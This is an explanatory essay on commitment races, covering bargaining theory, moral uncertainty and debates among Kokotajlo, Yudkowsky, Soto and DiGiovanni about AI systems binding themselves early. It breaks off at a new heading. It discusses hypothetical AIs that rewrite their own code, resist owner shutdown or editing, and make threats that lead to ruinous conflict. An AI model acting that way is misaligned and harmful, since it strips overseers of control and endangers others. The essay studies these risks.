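# Commitment races and the pressure on morally uncertain agents to fix their values early

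## Binding commitments, bargaining and moral uncertainty

In a commitment race, each agent wants to bind itself before it learns what the others have committed to. The idea grew out of bargaining theory, where a party that cannot back down often gets the better deal. It matters for artificial intelligence because software may be able to bind itself earlier and more tightly than people can. One worry is that the pressure to commit early might lead morally uncertain agents to fix their values before they have finished thinking about them.

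An AI system with a claim on a large tract of land might have 60% confidence in an ethical theory on which some kinds of animal count for more than others, and 40% in a theory on which every creature that counts at all counts equally. The two theories would use the land differently. A second system, with its own aims, wants the same land. A fight would badly damage both systems, but whichever can show that it will not back down will probably get most of what it wants. The first system would like to think about ethics for another year, but its rival may make a binding commitment in the meantime and leave it to adapt. If the first system commits today, it must choose what to hold out for based on a 60/40 guess that another year of thought might have reversed.

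### What makes a commitment binding

A commitment fixes an agent's later conduct, or attaches a heavy penalty to changing it, even if the agent would later prefer to act differently. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying the house for even $16,100 would now cost him $21,100, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

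The bet works only because the seller learns of it. A commitment is credible when the other party believes that the agent will keep it, and *Conditional Recall* (2025), in reviewing such devices, notes that a commitment without credibility has no value. Schelling calls a commitment that the seller cannot see "a needless surrender of flexibility". The commitment must also be hard to undo, and a contract can be easier to undo than it looks. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and point out that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing.

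In other examples from Schelling's essay, a party commits itself by giving up a power instead of adding a penalty. A buyer may act for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Union officials who want a wage of $2, and expect an offer of $1.60, may stir up their members until the officials would lose their posts if they accepted less. A driver may speed up until he cannot stop, so that the other driver, who sees this, has to give way. The committed party thereby leaves the other side with the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage, a term Schelling borrowed from accident law. He granted that an observer can seldom tell whether the tactic is deliberate or accidental, but in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he recalled continually seeing his ideas at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

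The tactic is dangerous because both sides can use it. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely, so the first person to make a firm offer wins and ends the bargaining. But if the two parties bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. If those offers commit them to incompatible prices, they lose a sale that would have suited them both.

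People bind themselves imperfectly. The buyer can still accept the $5,000 loss, and the union official can still defy the members. Software may be able to bind itself more directly, since it can alter its own code, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in his 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem*. A program that has deleted its instructions for backing down won't later be tempted to back down. It might also build a successor that acts in its place, with the demand written in from the start. And it can show its code to others as proof of the commitment. In program equilibrium, a game-theoretic setting that *Conditional Recall* traces to Tennenholtz in 2004, agents commit to programs and read each other's before they interact.

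The proof fails if nobody can fully inspect the code, or if someone changes it after the inspection. A commitment can also fail if it depends on modifying an agent's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because the user could shut the agent down (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025). The firmest commitments would therefore come from software that no owner can switch off or edit.

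### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gains by holding firm if the other yields, but both lose badly if neither yields. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use the game to study commitments by AI systems, and their payoffs also fit the land dispute. The table lists the AI's payoff first and the rival's second, and ε is a number between 0 and 1, here a small one.

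| | Rival yields | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **AI yields** | −ε, −ε | −1, 0 |
| **AI holds firm** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the most, given what the others do. If the rival will yield, the AI's best response is to hold firm, since 0 is better than −ε. If the rival will hold firm, the AI should yield and take −1, because a crash gives it −10. When the AI does not know what the rival will do, it has to weigh the chance of a crash, which is far worse than any other outcome. With ε at 0.5, holding firm is better only if the AI puts the chance of a firm rival below about 5%. If the AI can show that it has bound itself to hold firm, the rival no longer faces this uncertainty, and its best response is to yield.

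Predicting what an AI will do can affect a rival in the same way as seeing it act. Macé and colleagues suppose that the rival moves first but can perfectly foresee how the AI will react. The AI's policy, meaning its reaction to each move the rival might make, is then what matters. The AI has four possible policies.

| The AI's policy | The rival's best response | The AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Yield whatever the rival does | Hold firm | −1 |
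| Yield to a firm rival, hold firm against a yielding one | Hold firm | −1 |
| Hold firm against a firm rival, yield to a yielding one | Yield | −ε |
| Hold firm whatever the rival does | Yield | 0 |

An agent that always makes the best response to what it sees follows the second policy and gets −1. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy based on its beliefs at an earlier point and keeps to it whatever it learns later. It picks the policy σ that maximizes U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) · u(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is the value of an outcome, and p(σ → o) is its probability, under the starting beliefs, if the agent adopts σ. Here the agent holds firm whatever happens and gets 0.

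Oddly, if the rival held firm anyway, the AI would do better at that moment by yielding, but an updateless AI would crash instead. Even *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a critical essay from 2024, concedes that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible as judged by its starting beliefs. Whether an agent should give its starting beliefs that much authority is a separate question.

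### Acting under moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty means having some confidence in each of several ethical theories that disagree about what to do. It differs from doubt about the facts, since an agent may know exactly how many animals each plan would save and still not know whether a giraffe counts for more than a canary. Some philosophers deny that any special rule governs such cases, but others have proposed several rules, which can give different answers.

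A case in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, illustrates this. Water is about to flood two mine shafts, with ten giraffes in Shaft A and twenty canaries in Shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither leaves six giraffes and twelve canaries alive. Half-blocking both washes debris into the water and kills them all. On the philosopher Peter Singer's view, all the animals count equally. On Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view, as the example simplifies it, a canary's claim is a quarter as strong as a giraffe's. The paper splits confidence evenly between the two views, but the table gives Kagan's 60% and Singer's 40%, the same split as the AI's in the land dispute.

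| Option | Kagan's view (60%) | Singer's view (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Block neither | 9 | 18 | 12.6 |
| Half-block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(For blocking neither, Kaczmarek and colleagues print 8 and 16, which do not match the survivors they list. The ranking comes out the same.)

The most popular rule in the literature is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the overall strength of the reasons for it if that theory is true. The agent multiplies each theory's figure by its confidence in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. Here the agent blocks neither shaft, although both theories rank that option second. The rule treats moral doubt much as an insurer treats doubt about facts, and it takes into account how much is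 at stake according to each theory. It also needs a common scale. The table has one only because a giraffe counts as 1 on both views, and for theories that differ more deeply it is hard to say what a shared unit would be.

A simpler rule is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. The AI would follow Kagan's view and block Shaft A. This rule needs no common scale, since the agent never compares one theory's figures with another's. For the same reason, the agent ignores the less credible theory, however high the stakes are under it. A small change in confidence, such as a fall from 51% to 49%, can also reverse the agent's whole course of action.

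Bargaining approaches treat the theories as parties who have to reach a deal. In a moral parliament, each theory sends delegates in proportion to the agent's confidence in it, so Kagan's view would hold 60 of 100 seats, and the delegates negotiate over what the agent does. Kaczmarek and colleagues reach a similar idea by way of charity, where some donors who are unsure between two theories split their money in proportion to their confidence in each. In the mine, each theory would use its share on its own shaft and every animal would drown. Delegates who could make a deal would avoid that. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no deal. That is again blocking neither shaft, with a product of 9 × 18 = 162, against 100 for blocking either one. Weighting the gains by confidence does not change the choice.

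The representatives could know each other's preferences and still fail to cooperate. In another of the paper's cases, one theory favors more births and the other favors fewer. Each representative would fund its own theory's cause whatever the other did, and the donations would cancel out, though both would rather have funded malaria nets. So the representatives within a single agent can face a bargaining problem with each other, besides the agent's problem with its rival.

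### Reflection and value lock-in

The AI's 60/40 split is its current view. Reflection, meaning further thought, argument and evidence, may change an agent's confidence in ethical theories. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay whose author doubts that there are objective moral truths, describes the goal of reflection as a person's "idealized values", the ones they would hold if "perfectly wise and informed". The essay imagines a person pursuing this goal with the help of a superintelligent adviser fluent in several schools of philosophy and virtual-reality experiments with copies of themselves.

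Reflection of this kind has to end, or it produces nothing to act on. If there were one true morality, the thinker could stop on seeing it. Without one, the essay argues, no moment is obviously right for moving from open-minded learning to settled convictions, and people may differ in when they should do it. This makes it harder to say whether an agent has committed before it "finished" reflecting, since the finish may be partly a matter of choice.

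Value lock-in occurs when an agent's values are fixed so that later reflection cannot change what it pursues. A strong conviction is not locked in if a good argument could still change it. An agent can also lock in its uncertainty. If an AI permanently divided the seats in its moral parliament 60/40 between two theories, it would keep acting on that split even if later arguments persuaded it that the second theory was almost certainly true.

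### The argument in outline

Macé and colleagues study agents that commit before thinking of some relevant possibility, and they do not settle whether such agents should also stay open to revising their values. The argument that a commitment race could fix an agent's values has four steps.

1. **Committing first pays.** In Chicken, an agent that visibly binds itself to hold firm gets 0, and the rival, making its best response, takes −1.
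2. **So agents commit before they have finished thinking.** While an agent is still thinking, its rival may bind itself. Each therefore has a reason to commit sooner than it would if it were alone.
3. **Commitments carry values with them.** An agent has to hold out for something, and what it holds out for depends on what it values. Schelling observed that convincing commitments usually rest on a principle: it is hard to look immovable about a wage of $2.07½, and easier to look immovable about profit sharing that happens to come to $2.07½. An AI that binds itself to a principle for using the land binds itself to the ethical view behind the principle.
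4. **So an uncertain agent fixes its values early.** The AI that gave one theory 60% and the other 40% now acts on that day's judgement for good, whatever further reflection would have taught it.

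## Why the first to commit gains

The argument that a race could fix an agent's values starts from the claim that committing first gives an agent an advantage. Kokotajlo's 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*, explains which agents this applies to and why they would commit knowing less than they would like.

### Agents that threaten and give in

The post is about consequentialists, Kokotajlo's word for agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how a situation came about, so if a rival has deliberately made giving in the better option, the agent gives in despite the rival's bad behaviour.

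Kokotajlo describes these agents as bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. So when two of them meet, the one that commits first can control much of what the other does. A proud or hot-tempered victim would be a worse target, since he might refuse even if refusing hurt him.

Reputation usually limits this. A child who cares only about consequences may still refuse to hand over his lunch money, because paying once invites more bullying. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for this to work. He adds that repeated dealings don't guarantee protection. According to the folk theorem, a result in game theory, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable when the same players keep meeting, and some of those outcomes favour whoever committed first.

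The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, had already imagined a world much like this one. Its people are never self-denying, meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. They are also transparent, so they cannot deceive each other. For Parfit, saying that I will do X unless you do Y is a warning if X would be worse only for you, and a threat if X would be worse for both of us. Threats ordinarily fail in this world because everyone can see that the speaker would not carry them out.

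One of them would therefore benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when doing so harms him. Everyone would see the change and believe him. He could then demand the largest share of the benefits in return for cooperating, and the others would agree because refusing would leave them worse off.

Parfit imagines two men on a desert island. One has a bomb that could blow up the island and becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when doing so harms him. By threatening to set off the bomb, he forces the other to work for him. He has to leave the other man a life worth living, or the threat would lose its force. The enslaved man can't escape by killing the owner, because the bomb explodes unless the owner regularly dials a secret number. But he can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats even when he knows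 that he will suffer for it. Once the owner can see this, making another threat would only oblige him to blow himself up.

The escape depends on timing. Parfit notes that the bomb's owner had foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore any such change in the other man. If he had made that threat first, becoming a threat-ignorer would have caused the explosion.

In Parfit's continuation of the story, the owner one day forgets that the other man has changed and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut. The other man refuses, the owner carries out the threat, and both die. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. The story also shows a practical danger of commitments, since even one that nearly always works still binds when somebody makes a mistake.

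In an appendix, Parfit considers what happens as more people become threat-fulfillers or threat-ignorers. A threat-fulfiller gains most while nobody else ignores threats, and gains nothing once everybody does. A threat-ignorer avoids losses but never ends up better off than he would have been in a world without threats. So the large gains go to people who become threat-fulfillers early. Parfit thinks it would probably be better for each person to acquire both dispositions, whatever the others did. Yet if everyone acquired them, everyone might be worse off than before, because nobody could gain from threats and someone might still make one by mistake.

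### First in what each agent has learned

On the island, each man sees the other change as it happens. Committing first is harder to define when agents can predict each other. Kokotajlo says that the order does not depend on the clock, because each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own timeline, adapting each choice to the commitments it has learned of by then.

Suppose that the AI in the land dispute reads its rival's code on Monday and learns that on Friday the rival will bind itself to demand most of the land, whatever anyone else does. The AI could still bind itself on Tuesday. But it now knows that this would lead to a fight, so if it cares only about consequences, it gives way, and the rival wins even though the AI could have committed first. If the AI had instead bound itself without looking, and the rival had read the AI's code, the rival would have had to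 give way.

Learning about a rival can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position. Schelling gave the example of two parties who bargain by letter. A party who cannot receive messages may have the advantage, provided the other side knows this, because news of the other's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. Schelling also pointed out that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. But the customer has to be out before the racketeer commits himself, because once a binding threat is on its way, not hearing about it only makes disaster more likely.

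Predicting a rival's commitment works much like seeing it, so thinking can have the same effect as reading messages. According to Kokotajlo, this puts special pressure on agents that might become updateless, because adopting a whole policy amounts to making many commitments at once. No real agent can foresee everything that follows from what it already knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and other programs before it settles on a policy. An agent that thinks for longer may discover commitments that it then has to adapt to.

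The pressure is greatest in what Kokotajlo calls acausal bargaining, where the parties may never communicate and each acts on its predictions of how the others reason. He describes many others watching the agent's thoughts, so it cannot bluff and always has a reason to commit before thinking further. He credits Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with describing the problem before he did.

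Kokotajlo expects the agents to weigh the influence they gain by committing against the benefit of learning more first. An agent that is also unsure of its values has even more to learn. But he claims that the wish for influence makes agents commit much sooner than they otherwise would. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can pass, which makes a pot of money grow, or take most of the pot and end the game. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to take the money just before the other does.

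### Dividing ten units

In a simple game, two agents have to divide 10 units of something they both want. Each either waits or commits to demanding d units, where d is more than 5 and less than 10, without seeing the other's choice. If both wait, they split the units equally. If only one commits, it gets d and the other gets the rest. If both commit, their demands add up to more than 10, so they get nothing. The table lists the agent's share first and the rival's second.

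| | Rival waits | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent waits** | 5, 5 | 10 − d, d |
| **Agent commits** | d, 10 − d | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken. There are two stable outcomes in which one agent commits and the other waits, but two identical agents have no way to tell which of them should do which. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each agent commits with the same probability p. For an agent to leave its choice to chance in this way, committing and waiting must be equally good for it:

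- Waiting gives 5(1 − p) + (10 − d)p on average.
- Committing gives d(1 − p) on average.

Setting the two equal gives (d − 5)(1 − p) = (10 − d)p. The left side is the agent's gain from committing when the rival waits, and the right side is its loss from committing when the rival commits too, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for p gives p = (d − 5)/5. Substituting this into the formula for committing gives each agent an expected d(10 − d)/5 units. The probability that both commit and clash is p².

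| Demand d | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Units each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

Clashes account for the whole difference between what the agents get and the 5 units each would get if both waited. At a demand of 9, they clash 64% of the time and waste all 10 units, which loses 6.4 units on average, or 3.2 for each agent. A larger demand is tempting because it brings in more when it succeeds, but it also leaves less for an agent that waits. Waiting brings in 4 units against a demand of 6 but only 1 against a demand of 9. That is not much better than a clash, so the agent has less reason to wait. Both agents would do better if neither could commit, but if one were sure to wait, the other would get more by committing.

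The game also shows that a player can lose by learning what the other has done. Suppose the rival can see whether the agent has committed before making its own choice, and the agent knows this. The agent is then certain to commit, because a rival that sees the commitment does best to wait. With a demand of 9, the rival gets 1 unit instead of the 1.8 it could expect when neither could see the other's choice. With a demand of 6, it gets 4 instead of 4.8. The rival loses 0.8 units in both cases.

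With no more clashes, the two agents together get 10 units instead of 3.6 at a demand of 9. But the agent that commits gains more than the whole improvement, which leaves its rival worse off. Once the agent has committed, the rival is better off knowing, since 1 unit is more than nothing. The rival loses because the agent knows in advance that the rival will look. So each agent has a reason to make itself unable to look, even though nothing would be wasted if one committed and the other looked.

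Economists have studied such clashes in more general models. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Crawford (1982) let bargainers take back their commitments by accepting a loss whose size only they knew. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that the bargainers can fail to agree, and that if a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure. This is because a commitment that is probably easy to take back is tempting to try, and if both sides try one, both will occasionally find that they would lose too much by backing down.

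Bargainers can also fail to agree when neither has secrets. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) model two negotiators who can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. In the only equilibrium that treats the two alike, they very probably fail to agree, even though they can pay each other for concessions. The paper concludes that the only workable alternative to costly conflict is for one party to have authority over the other.

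Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, considered commitments that may fail. They repeatedly eliminated every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. If attempts to commit always succeed, three outcomes remain. One side gets everything in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with probability q below 1, only one outcome remains, and its probability of conflict is q². At 90% reliability, conflict occurs 81% of the time.

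Unreliable commitments don't calm the race, and a variant of the ten-unit game helps to explain why. Suppose that the rival tries to commit to taking all 10 units and succeeds 90% of the time. When it succeeds, the agent gets nothing whether or not it has also tried to commit, so trying can help only when the rival fails. In that case, an agent that waited gets 5 units, and an agent whose own attempt worked gets 10. The rival fails and the agent succeeds 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9), so trying adds 0.45 units on average. If an attempt uses up less than that, both agents try, even though they clash 81% of the time and expect only 0.95 units each before subtracting what the attempt uses up.

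### Limits of the model

The ten-unit game gives both agents the same fixed demand, although a careful agent might prefer a small, safe one. It also has only one moment of choice, so an agent that waits learns nothing. The game therefore includes the losses from clashes but omits whatever an early committer gives up by not thinking for longer.

The commitments in the game are also absolute. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets the parties back down. The two sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side either sticks to its own or accepts the other's offer, with a penalty that grows with the size of its concession. If both stick, they play another round, and the delay leaves them worse off because they are impatient. In every equilibrium the parties eventually divide the whole surplus, sometimes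 after a delay. Dutta represents bargainers who know each other well with equilibria in which the parties never follow a plan that both would rather replace, and in those they agree at once. So a clash that destroys everything in the ten-unit game may only cause a delay if the parties can try again.

Dutta's model also gives a bargainer a reason to be moderate. A modest demand leaves the opponent room to back down, which weakens its commitment, while an extreme demand leaves it little room and makes it stand firm. This is little reassurance about software that has deleted its instructions for backing down, because it cannot take part in a second round.

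Adding bargainers can make waste more or less likely. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare that they will vote against any offer below a certain threshold. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the surplus. Equilibria without waste exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority can pass an offer, no equilibrium wastes anything, presumably because the others can leave out a stubborn member. Several AI systems that could each start a damaging fight would be closer to the case where everyone must agree.

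People also seem to commit less aggressively than game theory predicts. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In one version, the responder could bind herself in advance to reject low offers, which gave her the same incentives as a proposer normally has. Responders used this power but demanded less than proposers did. An agent that cared only about its own share would have no reason to demand less.

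### Two definitions of bullying

In the ten-unit game, the agents clash because each is trying to get more than half. Kokotajlo describes a clash between two AIs that only want to protect themselves. Both think for a while about game theory and commitment races, then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

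The Nash solution, as in the flooded mine, picks the division with the largest product of gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If the parties value every unit equally, both solutions give them 5 units each, so the choice between the solutions makes no difference in the ten-unit game.

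The choice of bargaining solution matters if the parties have different needs. Suppose Agent A can use all 10 units, but Agent B can use only 5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which is x(10 − x) if B gets x units. Since x is at most 5, the product is largest when x is 5, and each agent gets 5 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible gain, which is 10 units for A and 5 for B. That fraction is two thirds, so A gets 6⅔ units and B gets 3⅓.

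If A follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B follows the Nash rule, A claims 6⅔ units and B claims 5, which together exceed the total by 1⅔ units. By its own rule, each agent is claiming exactly its fair share and must punish the other as a bully. A war over the difference could easily destroy far more than 1⅔ units. If the agents had adopted each other's rules, A would claim 5 and B would claim 3⅓, and they would have nothing to fight over. Whether their claims conflict depends on which agent holds which rule, and neither agent knew that when it committed.

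Bargaining theory does not settle which rule is right. Dutta notes that models in which the parties take turns making offers tend to support the Nash solution. His own model, built around commitment, supports a third rule, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977 and which differs from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It keeps the two parties' gains in a fixed ratio, which in his model depends on how patient they are and how much they lose by backing down. Two careful designers could therefore reach different rules by starting from different models of bargaining.

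Intelligence may not be enough for an AI to foresee such a disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit early, when they may not be very wise, at least about bargaining. Even an AI wiser than its designers could make mistakes that they had not anticipated.

### AI systems compared with people

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why threats and costly fights may not be as rare among advanced AI systems as they are among people today. The most direct is that software can bind itself by altering its own code. An AI could use this ability to adopt the grim trigger, a game-theory strategy that answers a single offence with permanent punishment. People cannot normally take on such a commitment at will. Kokotajlo's example is Inigo Montoya, a fictional character who devotes his life to revenge only after his father is murdered. Kokotajlo also thinks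 that AI systems will find it easier to convince others that their commitments are real, and that some of them will be harder to retaliate against.

He expects reputation to restrain them less as well. If a threat is severe enough, the victim may give in despite the damage to its reputation. An AI may also doubt that there are other powerful agents who would exploit it for giving in. This argument is less clear-cut than the others because reputation can also make threats more credible. Schelling pointed out that a union facing many negotiations can convincingly refuse to concede in one, since conceding would weaken it in the rest. If reputation mattered less, an AI would lose this way of holding firm, although one that could rewrite its own code might not need it.

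Kokotajlo's last reply is that people do carry out brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority governs them. He thinks an AI that behaved only as well as people would not be good enough.

Two anecdotes in the post show how people may be much better off for being bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have ended very badly if she had been able to commit to it. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He now says he is glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

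He labelled the post "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and wrote that he did not consider disastrous commitments the default outcome. He ended by saying that he was not certain the problem was a big one but that it might be, especially if agents really can bargain without any contact. In that case, he thought, solving bargaining could matter more than giving AI systems the right values, because a well-meaning AI that fought with every other value system might do more harm than an AI with a worthless goal. In a note added in September 2020, he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

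Kokotajlo also considered that an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment might fall for many other bad arguments for acting immediately, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised the stronger objection that capable agents would not give in to such commitments, which would leave their rivals little reason to race.

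## Whether capable agents would race to commit

Yudkowsky's objection is that a race needs players who respond foolishly, by giving in as soon as a rival looks committed.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky's example is a division like the one in the ten-unit game. A rival demands 6 of the 10 units and will leave both sides with nothing unless it gets them. The agent thinks 5 each is fair. It could give in and get 4, but Yudkowsky would have it accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The rival then gets just under 5 units on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5, which the agent always accepts.

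The same method works for any demand d above 5. The agent accepts with a probability just under 5/d, so the rival averages just under 5 units whatever it demands. The agent keeps 10 − d units when it accepts, so it expects about (10 − d) × 5/d units.

| Rival's demand | Agent accepts just under | Agent expects about | Agent gets by giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 | 4 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 | 3 |
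| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 | 1 |

So the agent loses out by sometimes refusing when a rival does make the demand. If the rival demands 6, the agent expects 3.3 units when it could have had 4. It keeps this policy because a rival who foresees the refusals has no reason to demand more than 5. Committing earlier doesn't help the rival either, since the agent's chance of accepting depends on the size of the demand, not on when the rival committed to it.

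The worst the agent does to the rival is turn down a deal, which is much milder than the grim trigger. Yudkowsky says he is not locked into warfare with those who demand 6 and does not look for ways to attack what they value, because he would not want a world full of agents who do that.

Yudkowsky's suspicion of commitment races grew out of his thinking about the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Yudkowsky doubted that two highly intelligent agents who knew all about each other would have to betray each other, and this led him to develop a new decision theory. He recommends the same doubt about a story in which the agent that moves first, in some logical sense, gets 9 units and the other gets 1, especially if the less capable agent wins.

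### Agents that reason more narrowly

Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, since it sometimes turns down 4 units and gets nothing because of how the offer came about. He thinks agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle such cases well.

His doubt is about the AI systems that people will actually build. He expects that today's experts, if asked to explain rationality, would offer a standard theory on which an agent makes the best response to whatever it faces. Developers might build such a theory into an AI on purpose, or the AI might pick it up from its surroundings at an early, less capable stage. This narrow reasoning works well for an agent acting alone, and in many dealings with others, so nothing may correct it for a long time. By the time the AI can rewrite itself into something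 more sophisticated, it may already be thinking about commitment races and unable to get out of one.

### Two standards of fairness

Yudkowsky's rule depends on what the agent considers fair, and a rival may disagree. In the bullying example, Agent A claimed 6⅔ of the 10 units and Agent B claimed 5. Suppose both now follow Yudkowsky's rule instead of going to war.

- When B proposes to take 5 units, A thinks that B deserves only 3⅓, so it accepts just under two thirds of the time. B averages just under 3⅓, which it could have had for certain by accepting A's standard.
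- When A proposes to take 6⅔ units, B thinks that A deserves only 5, so it accepts just under three quarters of the time. A averages just under 5, which it could have had for certain by accepting B's standard.

Each agent's refusals push the other towards the refuser's idea of fairness, and the pressure is about equal on both sides. If neither gives way, they fail to reach a deal between a quarter and a third of the time. That is far better than all-out war, but it is not the efficient outcome one might expect from two very intelligent agents.

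Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Abram Demski, made this point against Yudkowsky. He imagined a rival that looks at the agent's notion of fairness and punishes the agent more the further that notion is from its own. The agent's best response would then be to adopt the rival's notion. So the agent has to choose between trying to shape its rival's incentives and adapting to those the rival has set. Soto thinks this choice is the basic difficulty in bargaining, and that an agent's early beliefs decide which option it takes.

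Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, would compete to be the more sophisticated player and so win the larger share. He expected them to play in a way that gives an opponent no reason to compete this way. If a rival were foolish enough to do so anyway, he would refuse every offer below 9 units, however sophisticated the rival was.

Soto granted that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why most of them would. Not wanting to reward rivals for outwitting each other is already an idea about fairness, and others may not share it. A young superintelligence might believe that most others will simulate it and adapt to what they find, which would give it a reason to be stubborn. If another agent refuses to give in to a stubborn rival, both do badly.

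Soto did not think greater intelligence would be enough to prevent commitment races. As a Go program improves, it beats people more easily, but it gets no better at beating a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining may be like playing against a copy, because smarter agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to get slightly more than their share. In 2024 he thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

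### Rivals that have already decided

The rule deters a rival only if the rival chooses its demand by predicting how the agent will respond. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, gives the name Fair Policy to the general form of the proposal, which is to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that it solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or the rival adapts to it.

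The ten-unit game gives a rough idea of how many rivals would have to adapt. Suppose some rivals predict the agent's policy before making a demand, while the others have already committed to 6 without looking. If the agent always gives in, all of them demand 6 and it gets 4 units. If it follows Yudkowsky's rule, the rivals who predict its policy demand 5, so it gets 5 from them but averages only 3.3 from the others. The rule does better than always giving in if more than 40% of rivals predict its policy. If the demand is 9 instead of 6, giving in yields only 1 unit, and the threshold falls to 10%.

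An agent that follows the Fair Policy has deliberately stopped its own policy from depending on its rival's, so that nobody can exploit it. DiGiovanni argues that it therefore can't be very confident that the rival hasn't done the same. A rival may expect many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and so make one.

He also doubts that nearly all capable agents would arrive at the Fair Policy on their own. An agent may have to bargain over something important long before it reaches its full capability. Two agents that accept the same decision theory may still understand the situation differently or give weight to different evidence about each other. And how well a bargaining method works depends on the other agents involved, so systems with different histories may learn different methods, each of which worked well where it was learned.

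Yudkowsky has suggested a way to make disagreements about fairness less damaging. Each side prepares a list of outcomes, starting with the one it thinks fair. Each later outcome is less fair to itself and also slightly worse for the other side. One agent's list might run (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with its own payoff first. If the two sides disagree, they move down their lists until they agree on an outcome, and both lose a little instead of everything. Neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

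DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both sides agree to it, but one side may prefer not to. In his example, a well-meaning AI called Friendly bargains with Clippy, an AI with bad goals that is confident Friendly will otherwise back down. Clippy reasons that if it agrees to the procedure, Friendly will have less to fear from a disagreement and will ask for more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could commit not to ask for more if Clippy joined, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is hard to check.

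DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, since a wider range of rivals will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he claims that a fight that wastes everyone's resources can still look like a good gamble beforehand, at least to an agent that has extreme preferences or is very confident that others will yield.

### A gap in decision theory

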